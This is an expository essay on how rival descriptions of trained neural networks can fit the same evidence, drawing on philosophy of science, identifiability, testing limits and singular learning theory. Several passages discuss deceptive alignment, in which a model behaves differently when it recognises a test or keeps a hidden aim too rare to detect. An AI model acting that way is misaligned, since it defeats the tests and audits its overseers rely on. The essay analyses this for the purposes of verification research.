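# Structural properties of trained models that no feasible experiment can distinguish

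## Rival descriptions and the same evidence

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence does not settle which of several incompatible claims is true. Philosophers of science have studied it for more than a century, mostly with examples from physics. It also arises in the study of artificial neural networks. Two descriptions of how a trained network works inside can be incompatible and still predict the same result for every feasible experiment.

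### Trained networks and descriptions of them

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as text in numerical form, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sums. A large language model has billions of weights. The intermediate results the network computes for a particular input are called activations. After training, the weights are fixed, while the activations change with every input.

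Training sets the network's weights, starting from random values and using a collection of examples called the training data. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower it. The empirical loss is the average loss over a sample of examples. Developers want to know the population loss, which is the average over the whole distribution the examples came from, but they can only estimate it. To do so, they hold back some examples, the test data, and measure the loss on those.

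*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Someone who has the full list of weights can calculate the output for any input and still not know, in general terms, how the network produces it. Describing the structure of what a network learned therefore means making claims that go beyond the list of weights, such as that the network stored its examples or found a rule, that one part of it handles grammar, or that it pursues a certain aim.

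Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the mechanisms inside it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into two phases. Researchers first look for a circuit, a minimal part of the network's computational graph (the diagram of which step feeds which) that produces a given behaviour. Then they explain each piece of the circuit in terms a human can follow. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists among its open challenges that one circuit can have several interpretations.

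### Three kinds of underdetermination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with an example in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper cannot have bought six oranges, which would cost $12, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. The total is not enough to determine which combination was bought, though an itemised receipt would be.

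The example has the features that *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter on the philosophical debate, treats as the basic structure. Knowing the evidence is not enough to know the explanation. Four oranges and two apples imply a bill of $10, but the bill does not imply that combination of fruit. The rivals must also really conflict, which excludes differences of notation, such as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In a network, swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the computation, so two descriptions that differ only by such a relabelling are not rivals.

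Holist underdetermination concerns what to do after a prediction fails. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described it at the start of the twentieth century. No hypothesis yields a prediction on its own; it needs other assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or one of those assumptions is wrong, but not which. Newton's optics, which took light to be a stream of particles, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. According to Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, this was evidence against the whole system behind the prediction, and physicists could have kept the particle hypothesis and changed another part of the system.

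Repairs of that kind are sometimes correct. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, recalls that when Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. In 1859 Leverrier likewise proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. No such planet exists, and physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's.

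When a test of a claim about a network fails, the researcher may not be able to tell which assumption was wrong. Suppose a researcher switches off a group of units thought to do the network's addition, and the network still adds correctly. The claim may be false, but it's also possible that other units compensate when these are off, or that the method of switching them off let some of the signal through. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to judge an illness by its effects on the whole patient, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately. A researcher who has the network's weights is closer to the watchmaker, which is an advantage over most sciences. But while a watchmaker can tell what a wheel does from its shape, reading an activation as "the carried digit" already requires a hypothesis about how the network represents numbers.

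Contrastive underdetermination concerns rival theories that all fit the same evidence. W. V. O. Quine held that we test our beliefs together, as a web, and that when experience contradicts them we can revise the web in many places. On his view, each revision produces a rival theory that fits the data. Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known example. Newton's mechanics predicts the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moves at a constant velocity, so no evidence could favour either version. Philosophers call such theories empirically equivalent, and they disagree about whether the difference between them warrants any belief.

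The usual analogy for contrastive underdetermination is fitting a curve to points on a graph. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against drawing much from this, because scientists rarely test fundamental hypotheses by fitting curves to points. The warning applies less to neural networks, because training one means fitting a function to a finite set of examples.

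Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected that what counts as observable depends on the instruments and background assumptions of the day. Both change, so a verdict of empirical equivalence holds only for a given state of science. For a network, it holds only for a given kind of access. Two descriptions may agree about every output, which is all that a researcher with black-box access can see, but disagree about what happens when someone with white-box access changes an activation.

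Transient underdetermination is a weaker form of the contrastive kind. Lawrence Sklar used the term for rivals that differ in their predictions but fit the evidence gathered so far equally, or at least reasonably, well. Kyle Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argued that this is the kind to take seriously because it recurs. His entry on underdetermination in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses mechanics as its main illustration. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics, and later for Descartes's, also supported successors that nobody had yet thought of. Stanford concedes that history offers only fallible support for expecting the same today. Tulodziecki doubts that it is very useful to distinguish temporary from permanent cases, since defenders of a losing theory can patch it after each defeat and so turn a series of temporary ties into a lasting one.

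Many disputes about trained networks fall between permanent and transient underdetermination. The rival descriptions imply different results for some possible experiment, so they are not empirically equivalent in van Fraassen's sense, but that experiment would require more data, computation or numerical precision than anyone has.

### Identifiability in principle and in practice

Statisticians have a more exact vocabulary for part of this. They call a parameter, an unknown number in a model, identifiable if ideal and unlimited evidence of a stated kind would fix its value uniquely. Take the model

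y = (a + b)x

and let the evidence be pairs of x and y. If a = 1 and b = 4, then y = 5x. If a = 2 and b = 3, then again y = 5x. A million perfect measurements would establish that a + b is 5 and reveal nothing about how the 5 divides. Brouwer and Eisenberg (2018), in *The underlying connections between identifiability, active subspaces, and parameter space dimension reduction*, use nearly the same example. The sum is identifiable, and a and b separately are not. All the pairs that add up to 5 make up an equivalence class, the set of all descriptions that a stated class of experiments cannot tell apart. One remedy is to rewrite the model as y = mx, with m standing for the sum. This loses nothing that the data contained.

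Observing a process over time may not distinguish rival descriptions of it either. *Parameter identifiability and input-output equations* (2020) works through the example of a quantity that grows at the rate a + b. Even a complete, error-free record of its growth depends only on the sum, so it cannot determine a and b separately.

The models in these examples lack structural identifiability because of their form. *Employing Observability Rank Conditions for Taking into Account Experimental Information a priori* (Villaverde, 2025) traces the concept to Bellman and Åström, who asked when measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can give insight into its internal structure. Whether a model is structurally identifiable is a yes-or-no question. Practical identifiability also depends on how scarce and noisy the real data are, and assessing it usually gives a range of values.

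Brouwer and Eisenberg illustrate the practical problem with the curve

y = Vx / (x + K)

which climbs and then levels off towards the height V, reaching half that height when x equals K. Perfect data fix both numbers. But if every measured x is much smaller than K, the curve is almost the straight line y = (V/K)x, and the data reveal little beyond the ratio. Compare V = 10 and K = 100 with V = 20 and K = 200. At x = 1 the two curves differ by about half a percent, and at x = 0.01 by about 0.005 percent. At x = 100 their heights are 5 and 6.7, and a crude instrument would do. Whether V and K are knowable in practice thus depends on how far out one can measure and how finely.

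According to *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), more informative data can overcome practical unidentifiability, but not structural unidentifiability unless the experimenter measures a different output. Someone who knows only the total of a bill, for example, can't find the individual prices by checking the total again, but can read them from an itemised receipt. For a network, running more prompts supplies more data of the same kind, whereas recording activations supplies a new kind.

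*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to explanations of networks. Several explanations can account equally well for the same inputs and outputs, and looking inside the network may not settle which is right, because a complex system may contain several mechanisms that would each suffice for the behaviour. Explanations that fit the available data equally well can then diverge without limit on new data. The paper also acknowledges that identifiability is so far only an analogy in this field, since nobody has yet set interpretability up as an explicit problem of statistical inference. This gap is serious because the question of identifiability makes sense only once somebody has specified the candidates and what counts as evidence. Both are clear for y = (a + b)x, but somebody has to supply them for a claim such as "this network understands addition".

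### Five disputed properties

The property may be geometric, such as the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. At the minimum reached by training, the loss may have exactly zero curvature in some directions, which makes the solution singular, or it may curve upwards very slightly, which makes the solution merely flat.

Another dispute is whether the network memorized its training examples one by one or learned a rule that generalizes to other inputs.

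Researchers who trace a behaviour to one circuit may find that a different circuit in the same network also accounts for it. The question is then which circuit, if either, the network uses.

Two models can also produce the same outputs but differ in mechanism, which is how a model arrives at an output. For example, two programs can produce identical sorted lists even if one keeps swapping neighbours that are out of order and the other repeatedly picks out the smallest item left.

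Finally, a model may behave well because it is aligned, meaning it has the aims its developers intended. It may instead be merely compliant, meaning it does what they want for some other reason under training and testing conditions.

Alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems the aims people intend, are interested in this subject mostly because of this last pair. Many safety claims concern what is inside a model: that it has no hidden aim, or that it refuses a dangerous request for a reason that will still hold next month. Tests sample behaviour on a limited set of inputs. *Underdetermination in Science* retells a case from primatology, due to Bortolotti, that has the same form. A hungry chimpanzee stands between two trainers and begs from the one who is facing it. It may understand that the trainer has to see the gesture, or it may have learned that trainers who face it tend to hand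 over food. The two explanations could predict different behaviour if the trainer facing the animal wore a blindfold. Much of the difficulty with AI models is finding an equivalent test.

Barez and colleagues judge that standard behavioural safety measures, such as training on human feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. This possibility resembles André Kukla's method for building a rival to any theory T, which is to suppose that the world obeys T when it is observed and follows some other law when it is not. Stanford replies that such a rival merely revives Descartes's all-powerful deceiver and poses no special problem for science. That reply seems right for planets or light, but it is weaker for a model that can recognise a test, because the claim that such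 a model behaves differently when unobserved is an ordinary hypothesis about what training produced.

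## What counts as a feasible experiment

A feasible experiment is a test that someone can run with stated access to a model and a stated budget of data, computation and numerical precision. The claim that no experiment can distinguish two descriptions of a network means little until those terms are clear. For example, a developer who has the weights and a month to work can run tests that a customer who can only query the model cannot.

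Cryptographers have a definition that suits this problem. Suppose that either P or Q is true, and that each implies a probability distribution over the results of an experiment. A distinguisher is a procedure that takes the results and returns 1 or 0. Its advantage is

|Pr(1 when P is true) − Pr(1 when Q is true)|

A coin toss has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) calls a generator of random-looking bits ε-pseudorandom against a class of distinguishers if none of them has an advantage above ε in telling its output from truly random bits. Likewise, two descriptions of a network are indistinguishable to a class of experiments if no experiment in the class has an advantage above some small ε. When P and Q are equally likely beforehand, an experimenter with an advantage of ε can guess correctly with probability (1 +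 ε)/2, so an advantage of 0.02 means being right 51 percent of the time.

Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, use "feasible" in a weaker sense. They require only that a result has zero chance of landing exactly on the border between acceptance and rejection, because no finite number of decimal places could settle such a case. A test that needs more data than the world contains can still meet that condition, so a definition for trained networks also has to limit the resources a test can use.

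### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) lists several kinds of access: black-box access to a model's outputs, white-box access to its weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as how the developer trained it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box level, at which the tester sees some internal quantities but not all. It counts the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further) as white-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. A reader therefore can't tell from the label alone which experiments were possible.

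A researcher with white-box access can record activations, or overwrite them while the network runs and watch the output. Suppose a network adds numbers, and the activation of one unit always equals the carried digit. Recordings can't show whether later layers use that unit or get the carry from somewhere else. Overwriting the activation with a wrong digit can show which is true, because the sum should come out wrong if later layers depend on the unit and right if they ignore it.

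Retraining varies the process that produced the network. The researcher changes the data, or the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, and trains again. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) reports 45 such runs, with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, with some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the output distributions of models that differ only in their seed. The models became alike early in training and then diverged, and only the larger ones slowly became alike again. These experiments show what a training procedure tends to produce, but they are weaker evidence about a particular network, which could be an outlier.

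People outside the company that develops a model usually have much less access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they rarely if ever receive a model's internals or training data. Charnock and colleagues treat technical information and time as separate parts of access, and note that two evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The same pair under different experiments

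A customer who pays to use a language model over the internet can't see whether the provider runs the original or a cheaper version with rounded weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a comparison between two samples of text. They took 25 prompts, drew an average of ten completions per prompt from each model, and checked whether completions from different models matched at fewer positions than completions from the same model. With false alarms held to 5 percent, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit arithmetic from 32-bit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that none of three text-based tests reliably detected the 8-bit versions of two models, Gemma and Mistral.

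The choice of test matters as well as the amount of text. Some of the tests Gao and colleagues considered would detect any difference given enough samples, but have little power when samples are few. The matching test does better on small samples, but it isn't guaranteed to detect every difference, because two different distributions can have a distance of zero by its measure.

A different kind of output can help more than a larger sample. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They then compared the text test of Gao and colleagues with their own test, which uses log-probabilities. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Their test sends the single letter "x", asks for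 one token in reply, and averages the log-probabilities over ten repeats. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the text test scored 0.670 and the log-probability test 0.915. The text test became reliable only when half the weights were deleted, whereas the log-probability test could detect the loss of about one weight in a thousand. Hourly checks for a year would cost $146 with the text test and 14 cents with the log-probability test. But only 23 percent of the services they could reach through one large gateway returned log-probabilities. Customers of the other services still have no practical way to distinguish many of the altered models from the originals.

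Numerical precision is a separate limit on experiments. Computers round the numbers they store, and BF16 and FP16 are two common 16-bit formats for storing them. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in both formats, always taking the highest-scoring next token so that chance played no part. The outputs differed on 49 to 100 percent of prompts, even though repeated runs within one format were bit-for-bit identical. The outputs began to diverge where two tokens had nearly equal scores, and one changed token often changed the rest of the text. For one small model on school mathematics problems, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001 where the outputs diverged and 5.9 where they agreed.

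Rounding can therefore make one model look like two, or hide a small difference between two models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that BF16 outputs also change with the type and number of processors and the number of requests processed together, and that 32-bit arithmetic almost removes the variation. Even the 64-bit format common in scientific work can't represent a change to the number 1 much smaller than 10⁻¹⁶, so a researcher needs slower software that carries extra digits to see one.

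### The statistical limit

However clever the test, the number of samples limits what it can achieve. A test between P and Q can go wrong by choosing Q when P is true, or by choosing P when Q is true. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derive the limit on these two error rates from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For n independent samples,

sum of the two error rates ≥ 1 − TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ)

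where Pⁿ and Qⁿ are the distributions of the whole set of n samples. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It equals the advantage of the best possible distinguisher with unlimited computation.

The distance for n samples is hard to calculate directly, so statisticians go through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P, Q). This is the average, over samples from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes the sample than Q does. It measures how much evidence one sample supplies on average, and for independent samples it adds up, so n samples supply n times as much. Pinsker's inequality turns the total into a bound on the distance:

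TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) ≤ √(n × KL(P, Q) / 2)

If KL = 10⁻¹⁶ and n = 10¹⁴ samples, then n × KL is 0.01, and the square root of half that is about 0.07. The two error rates therefore sum to at least about 0.93, compared with 1 for blind guessing. An experimenter who began with even odds would be right at most 53.5 percent of the time. Bringing both error rates down to 5 percent requires a distance of 0.9 and therefore at least 1.6 × 10¹⁶ samples, which would take about 500 years at a million samples a second.

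Differences this small can still be important. Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Model Selection and Parameter Estimation of One-Dimensional Gaussian Mixture Models*, study data drawn from either one bell curve or two overlapping ones, all of the same known width. If the two curves have equal weights and each centre lies d standard deviations from the midpoint, the divergence from the single curve is about d⁴/4, which falls to 10⁻¹⁶ when d is about 0.00014. Whether a population has one source or two is a difference in kind, but at that separation the bound above applies, and the data give almost no evidence about which is true. Liu and Zhang prove that any successful test needs at least on the order of 1/Δ⁴ samples, where Δ is the distance between the centres. Halving the distance therefore multiplies the samples needed by 16. For telling three nearly merged curves from two, it multiplies them by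 256 in the worst case.

The fourth power arises because the single curve has the same average as the pair, so their densities first differ at order d², and the divergence grows as the square of that difference. *Sample Complexity of Weak-Signal Latent-Variable Models* (Balanov, Bendory and Edidin, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Let β be the strength with which an unknown quantity affects the data. If two candidate values of that quantity first produce different data at order βʳ, telling them apart takes on the order of β⁻²ʳ samples. With β = 0.01, this is about ten thousand samples when r is 1 and about a trillion when r is 3. The actual number can be higher because effects of different orders may partly cancel.

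The divergence depends on the experiment as well as the two descriptions being compared. Log-probabilities separated models that short samples of text did not, because they carry more evidence per query. The choice of inputs also matters. If two networks answer differently on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have at most a 0.1 percent chance of including such an input, but someone who already knows one needs only a single query. When experimenters can choose their inputs as they go, the bound still holds, but it uses the largest divergence that any permitted input produces.

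### Differences that no efficient procedure can use

Sometimes data contain ample evidence that nobody can extract. A pseudorandom generator uses a fixed rule to stretch a short random string, the seed, into a long one. With a 128-bit seed and a million bits of output, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A truly random string is almost certain not to be one of them, so the total variation distance between the generator's output and truly random strings is practically 1. An observer with unlimited computing power could tell them apart from a single string by running the generator on every seed and looking for a match. At a billion billion seeds a second, this search would take about ten trillion years.

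*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a pseudorandom generator, which is one whose output no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from random bits with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. An advantage is negligible if, as the seed gets longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the seed's length. Equivalently, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the generator's next bit with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. More generally, two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage, however different they are statistically.

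One sample is enough here, but the calculation is infeasible, whereas the bell curves were easy to calculate with and the difficulty was having too few samples. Different access would remove this obstacle, because anyone who has the seed can run the generator and compare its output with the sample.

The statistical limit is a theorem, but the computational limit rests on the conjecture that pseudorandom generators exist. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* notes that this conjecture is equivalent to the existence of functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. The definition also concerns how running time grows with input length, so it doesn't settle what is practical at a given length. An algorithm that takes the tenth power of the input length is polynomial, yet needs 10³⁰ steps for an input of length 1,000. The computing budget for a feasible experiment therefore has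 to be a specific number of operations. The definition can apply to mechanisms as well as strings, for instance to a correct test for prime numbers and a shortcut whose errors nobody knows how to find.

### Presence and absence

Some claims can be tested in only one direction. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, considers the number of modes, or peaks, in an unknown probability density. Data can justify saying with 95 percent confidence that the density has at least three modes, but without further assumptions they can never justify saying that it has at most three.

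Donoho's procedure sets a lower limit on the number of modes, or peaks, in a density. The statistician finds the smallest number of peaks among all the densities that fit the data closely enough to lie within a 95 percent confidence region. If that number is three, the true density very probably has at least three peaks. The procedure can't set an upper limit, because the region always includes densities with extra peaks too slight to affect the sample noticeably.

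Genin and Kelly prove that, under mild conditions, data can verify a hypothesis only if, whenever it is true, it is also true of every distribution sufficiently similar to the real one. "This coin is biased" meets this condition because any coin with almost the same bias is also biased. "This coin is exactly fair" does not, because a biased coin's heads probability can be arbitrarily close to 0.5. Data can therefore refute exact fairness but not verify it, and the same is true of other claims that a measured quantity is exactly zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) applies the rule to causal claims, some of which no method can verify even as the data grow without limit.

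Experiments can show that a trained network has a structure but can't rule one out, just as data can show that a distribution has at least three modes but not that it has at most three. For example, an experiment can reveal a hidden aim by triggering behavior that serves it, but if a series of experiments finds nothing, the network may still have an aim whose effects are too small or too rare to have shown up. This is a problem for safety claims, many of which are claims that something is absent.

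A claim that something is absent becomes testable when it includes a minimum size for that thing. Liu and Zhang can rule out extra bell curves and recover the exact number because they assume that every curve has at least a certain weight and is at least a certain distance from its neighbours. For a network, the equivalent claim would be that it misbehaves on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs from a stated distribution. About 30,000 random tests without a failure support that claim with 95 percent confidence, provided the model behaves the same way in the tests as elsewhere.

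White-box access weakens the parallel, because the weights are a finite list that can be read in full, not a sample. For example, if every weight leading out of a unit is exactly zero, reading those weights proves that the unit has no effect on the output. For more complicated structures, the difficulty lies in doing the computation or in defining the structure precisely.

### Four classes of rival descriptions

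Given a stated kind of access, pairs of rival descriptions fall into four classes.

| Class | What puts a pair in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical in principle | Every permitted experiment has the same distribution of results under both descriptions | With outputs only: a network before and after two units swap places along with their weights |
| Different but beyond any budget | The results differ, but no realistic growth in resources would reveal it | Random bits and the output of a sound generator with a 128-bit seed |
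| Different but beyond today's budget | A known test would work with more samples, computation or precision than anyone now has | For the largest models: whether a structure appears under every seed or only under some |
| Merely not yet tested | Somebody could afford the test, and nobody has run it | A commercial service that nobody has compared with the published weights |

The last class can be large. Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each audit, and found that 11 had output distributions different from those of the weights Meta had released.

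People often confuse pairs of models that behave identically on every possible input with pairs that have agreed only on the inputs tried so far. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no polynomial-time procedure can certify alignment without error for all inputs. One step of the proof relies on networks that compute the same function on every possible input but differ in whether they are aligned, because they would respond differently to new conditions. But networks that give the same output for every input can't respond differently to new inputs. Much of Agarwal's evidence concerns networks that agree only on the training distribution, which some further experiment could in principle distinguish.

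The border between what is infeasible on today's budget and what is infeasible on any budget is less sharp. A divergence of 10⁻¹⁶ called for 500 years of sampling on one machine, but a thousand machines could finish in six months. With a divergence of 10⁻⁴⁰, a billion machines that each drew a billion samples a second would need about 500 trillion years. When the limit is computational, a better algorithm could suddenly move a pair from one class to the other. If nobody knows of a test or has an argument that none exists, the pair's class is unknown.

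## Singular solutions and merely flat ones

Training leaves a network at or near a minimum of the loss, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. The dispute over whether that minimum is singular or merely flat is the easiest of the five to study, because both terms have exact definitions and small cases can be settled with algebra alone.

### Curvature and volume

Near a minimum, the loss of a network with one weight is usually close to a parabola, and its second derivative measures how steeply the parabola rises. With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. If every eigenvalue is positive, the loss rises in all directions and the minimum is called regular. A flat minimum is a regular one with some very small eigenvalues, say 10⁻⁸. A minimum is singular if at least one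 eigenvalue is exactly zero.

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) apply these terms to whole statistical models. A model is regular only if different weights always give different distributions and no direction has zero curvature at a perfect fit. Ordinary neural networks are not regular, because swapping two units changes the weights but not the outputs. It is still an open question whether the curvature in a particular direction at a particular minimum is zero or only small.

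In a direction with a zero eigenvalue, the loss may stay constant, as it does for a weight with no effect, or rise more slowly than a parabola, as w⁴ does. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, therefore measures the volume V(ε) of the set of weights near the minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. If the loss is w², this set is the interval from −√ε to √ε, and V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, then V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 10⁻⁸, the first interval has length 0.0002 and the second has length 0.02, which is a hundred times as long.

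Watanabe proved that, under mild conditions, the volume shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, C is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 in the simplest cases. Lau and colleagues also give λ a meaning in bits: halving an already small tolerance ε means specifying the weights with about λ more bits.

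For a regular minimum with d weights, λ is d/2 however small the curvatures are, because curvature affects only the constant C. A flat regular minimum therefore has the same coefficient as a sharp one. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, describes a loss that is a sum of eight squares in a space of ten weights. Two directions are free, so λ is 4 instead of 5. Free directions can also cross, as in the loss a²b², which is zero along both axes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calculates that its coefficient is 1/2, compared with 1 for a regular minimum with two weights, and that its multiplicity is 2.

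### Free energy and generalization

A Bayesian learner begins with a probability for every setting of the weights and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts the data. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner, averaging over all settings, gave in advance to the n samples it has seen. Watanabe's formula for it is

Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n

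where Lₙ(w*) is the empirical loss at the best weights w*, and the terms left out grow no faster than log log n.

The second term comes from the volume of settings that stay plausible. A setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by ε has its probability multiplied by about e^(−nε), so only settings with ε below roughly 1/n stay plausible. They fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

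The average increase from Fₙ to Fₙ₊₁ is the learner's expected loss on the next sample. Going from n to n + 1 raises λ log n by about λ/n, so the expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by about λ/n. A solution with a smaller λ therefore generalizes better from the same amount of data, and it is also more probable. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the difference in free energy between two solutions with similar training loss as (λₐ − λ_b) log n. With λ values of 1/2 and 1/4 and n = 10¹², the more singular solution is about a thousand times more probable, apart from constant factors.

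These results describe a learner that averages over all plausible weights, whereas gradient descent, the usual training procedure, ends at one setting. Murfet says that nobody has systematically closed this gap. Larsson (2026) partly closes it in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. In that analysis, gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction drifts along the set of zero-loss weights towards its more singular parts. But the result requires the loss to be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. This excludes networks built from the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink. Larsson also leaves open whether the noisy process converges to the limit described. Levine points out that the theory does not ensure that the favoured solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut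 that works only on familiar inputs.

### An example with one weight

Consider a model with one trained weight w and a fixed constant c:

f(x) = c·w·x + w²(x² − 1)/√2

The input x comes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is always zero. The loss is the average of f(x)². Since x² averages 1 and x⁴ averages 3, the first term contributes c²w² and the second contributes w⁴ × (3 − 2 + 1)/2 = w⁴. The cross term averages zero because it contains only odd powers of x. The population loss is therefore exactly

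L(w) = c²w² + w⁴

with its minimum at w = 0.

If c = 0, the loss is w⁴, the minimum is singular, and λ = 1/4. If c is nonzero, the quadratic term is larger than the quartic term when w is small enough, so V(ε) is close to 2√ε/|c| for small ε, the minimum is regular, and λ = 1/2. Changing c from 0 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would therefore double λ.

The quadratic and quartic terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴. Above that loss the quartic term dominates, and V(ε) is nearly the same as if c were zero. A Bayesian learner with n samples is sensitive to losses of about 1/n, so the quadratic term starts to matter when n reaches about c⁻⁴, which is 10¹⁶ samples for c = 10⁻⁴.

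Suppose the measured outputs carry Gaussian noise with variance 1/2. The loss then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence per sample, and n times the loss is the average evidence against a given w from n samples, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). With n = 10¹² and w = 0.001, the quartic term contributes 1 nat and the quadratic term 0.01 nats. The learner's probabilities for different weights are therefore almost the same whether c is 10⁻⁴ or 0, and a researcher tracking its error as data accumulated would measure about 1/(4n) in both cases. The exact coefficient for c = 10⁻⁴ implies an error of 1/(2n), but the researcher would not see that value until n was well past 10¹⁶.

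Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same loss to argue for a coefficient that depends on scale. Instead of letting ε go to zero, they take the growth rate of V at a chosen ε:

λ(ε) = ε × d(log V)/dε

In the example this works out to (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²), where w is the weight at which the loss equals ε. It is close to 1/4 when w is much larger than c, 1/3 when they are equal, and close to 1/2 when w is much smaller. (Bushnaq and colleagues print the crossover as ε = c^(1/4), a slip for c⁴. With c = 10⁻⁴ it would put the change at a loss of 0.1 instead of about 10⁻¹⁶.)

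| Excess loss ε | Samples needed, about 1/ε | λ(ε) if c = 10⁻⁴ | λ(ε) if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹² | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 0.262 | 0.250 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 0.362 | 0.250 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 0.495 | 0.250 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 0.500 | 0.250 |

For predicting what a learner does with 10¹² samples, 0.251 is the useful number, and the exact coefficient of 1/2 is misleading.

Exact singularity may be rare in practice. Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, observe that a finite model seldom contains the true distribution completely, so the truth is often near a singularity but not on it. They studied the simple model y = a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)) plus noise, with the truth at a divergence from the singularity that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The learner's error was always below that of an equivalent regular model when N was four or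 more, but it was higher at some distances when N was two or three. A nearby singularity can therefore affect learning even if the minimum isn't singular.

### What access to the weights changes

After training, w = 0 and the model outputs zero for every input, whatever c is. No number of black-box queries can therefore distinguish c = 0 from c = 10⁻⁴, but a researcher with white-box access can do it with one calculation. The derivative of f with respect to w at w = 0 is c·x, which equals c at x = 1. Alternatively, the researcher can set w to 1 and run the model on x = 1, where the second term vanishes and the output is c. An ordinary computer is precise enough to distinguish 10⁻⁴ from 0 with either method.

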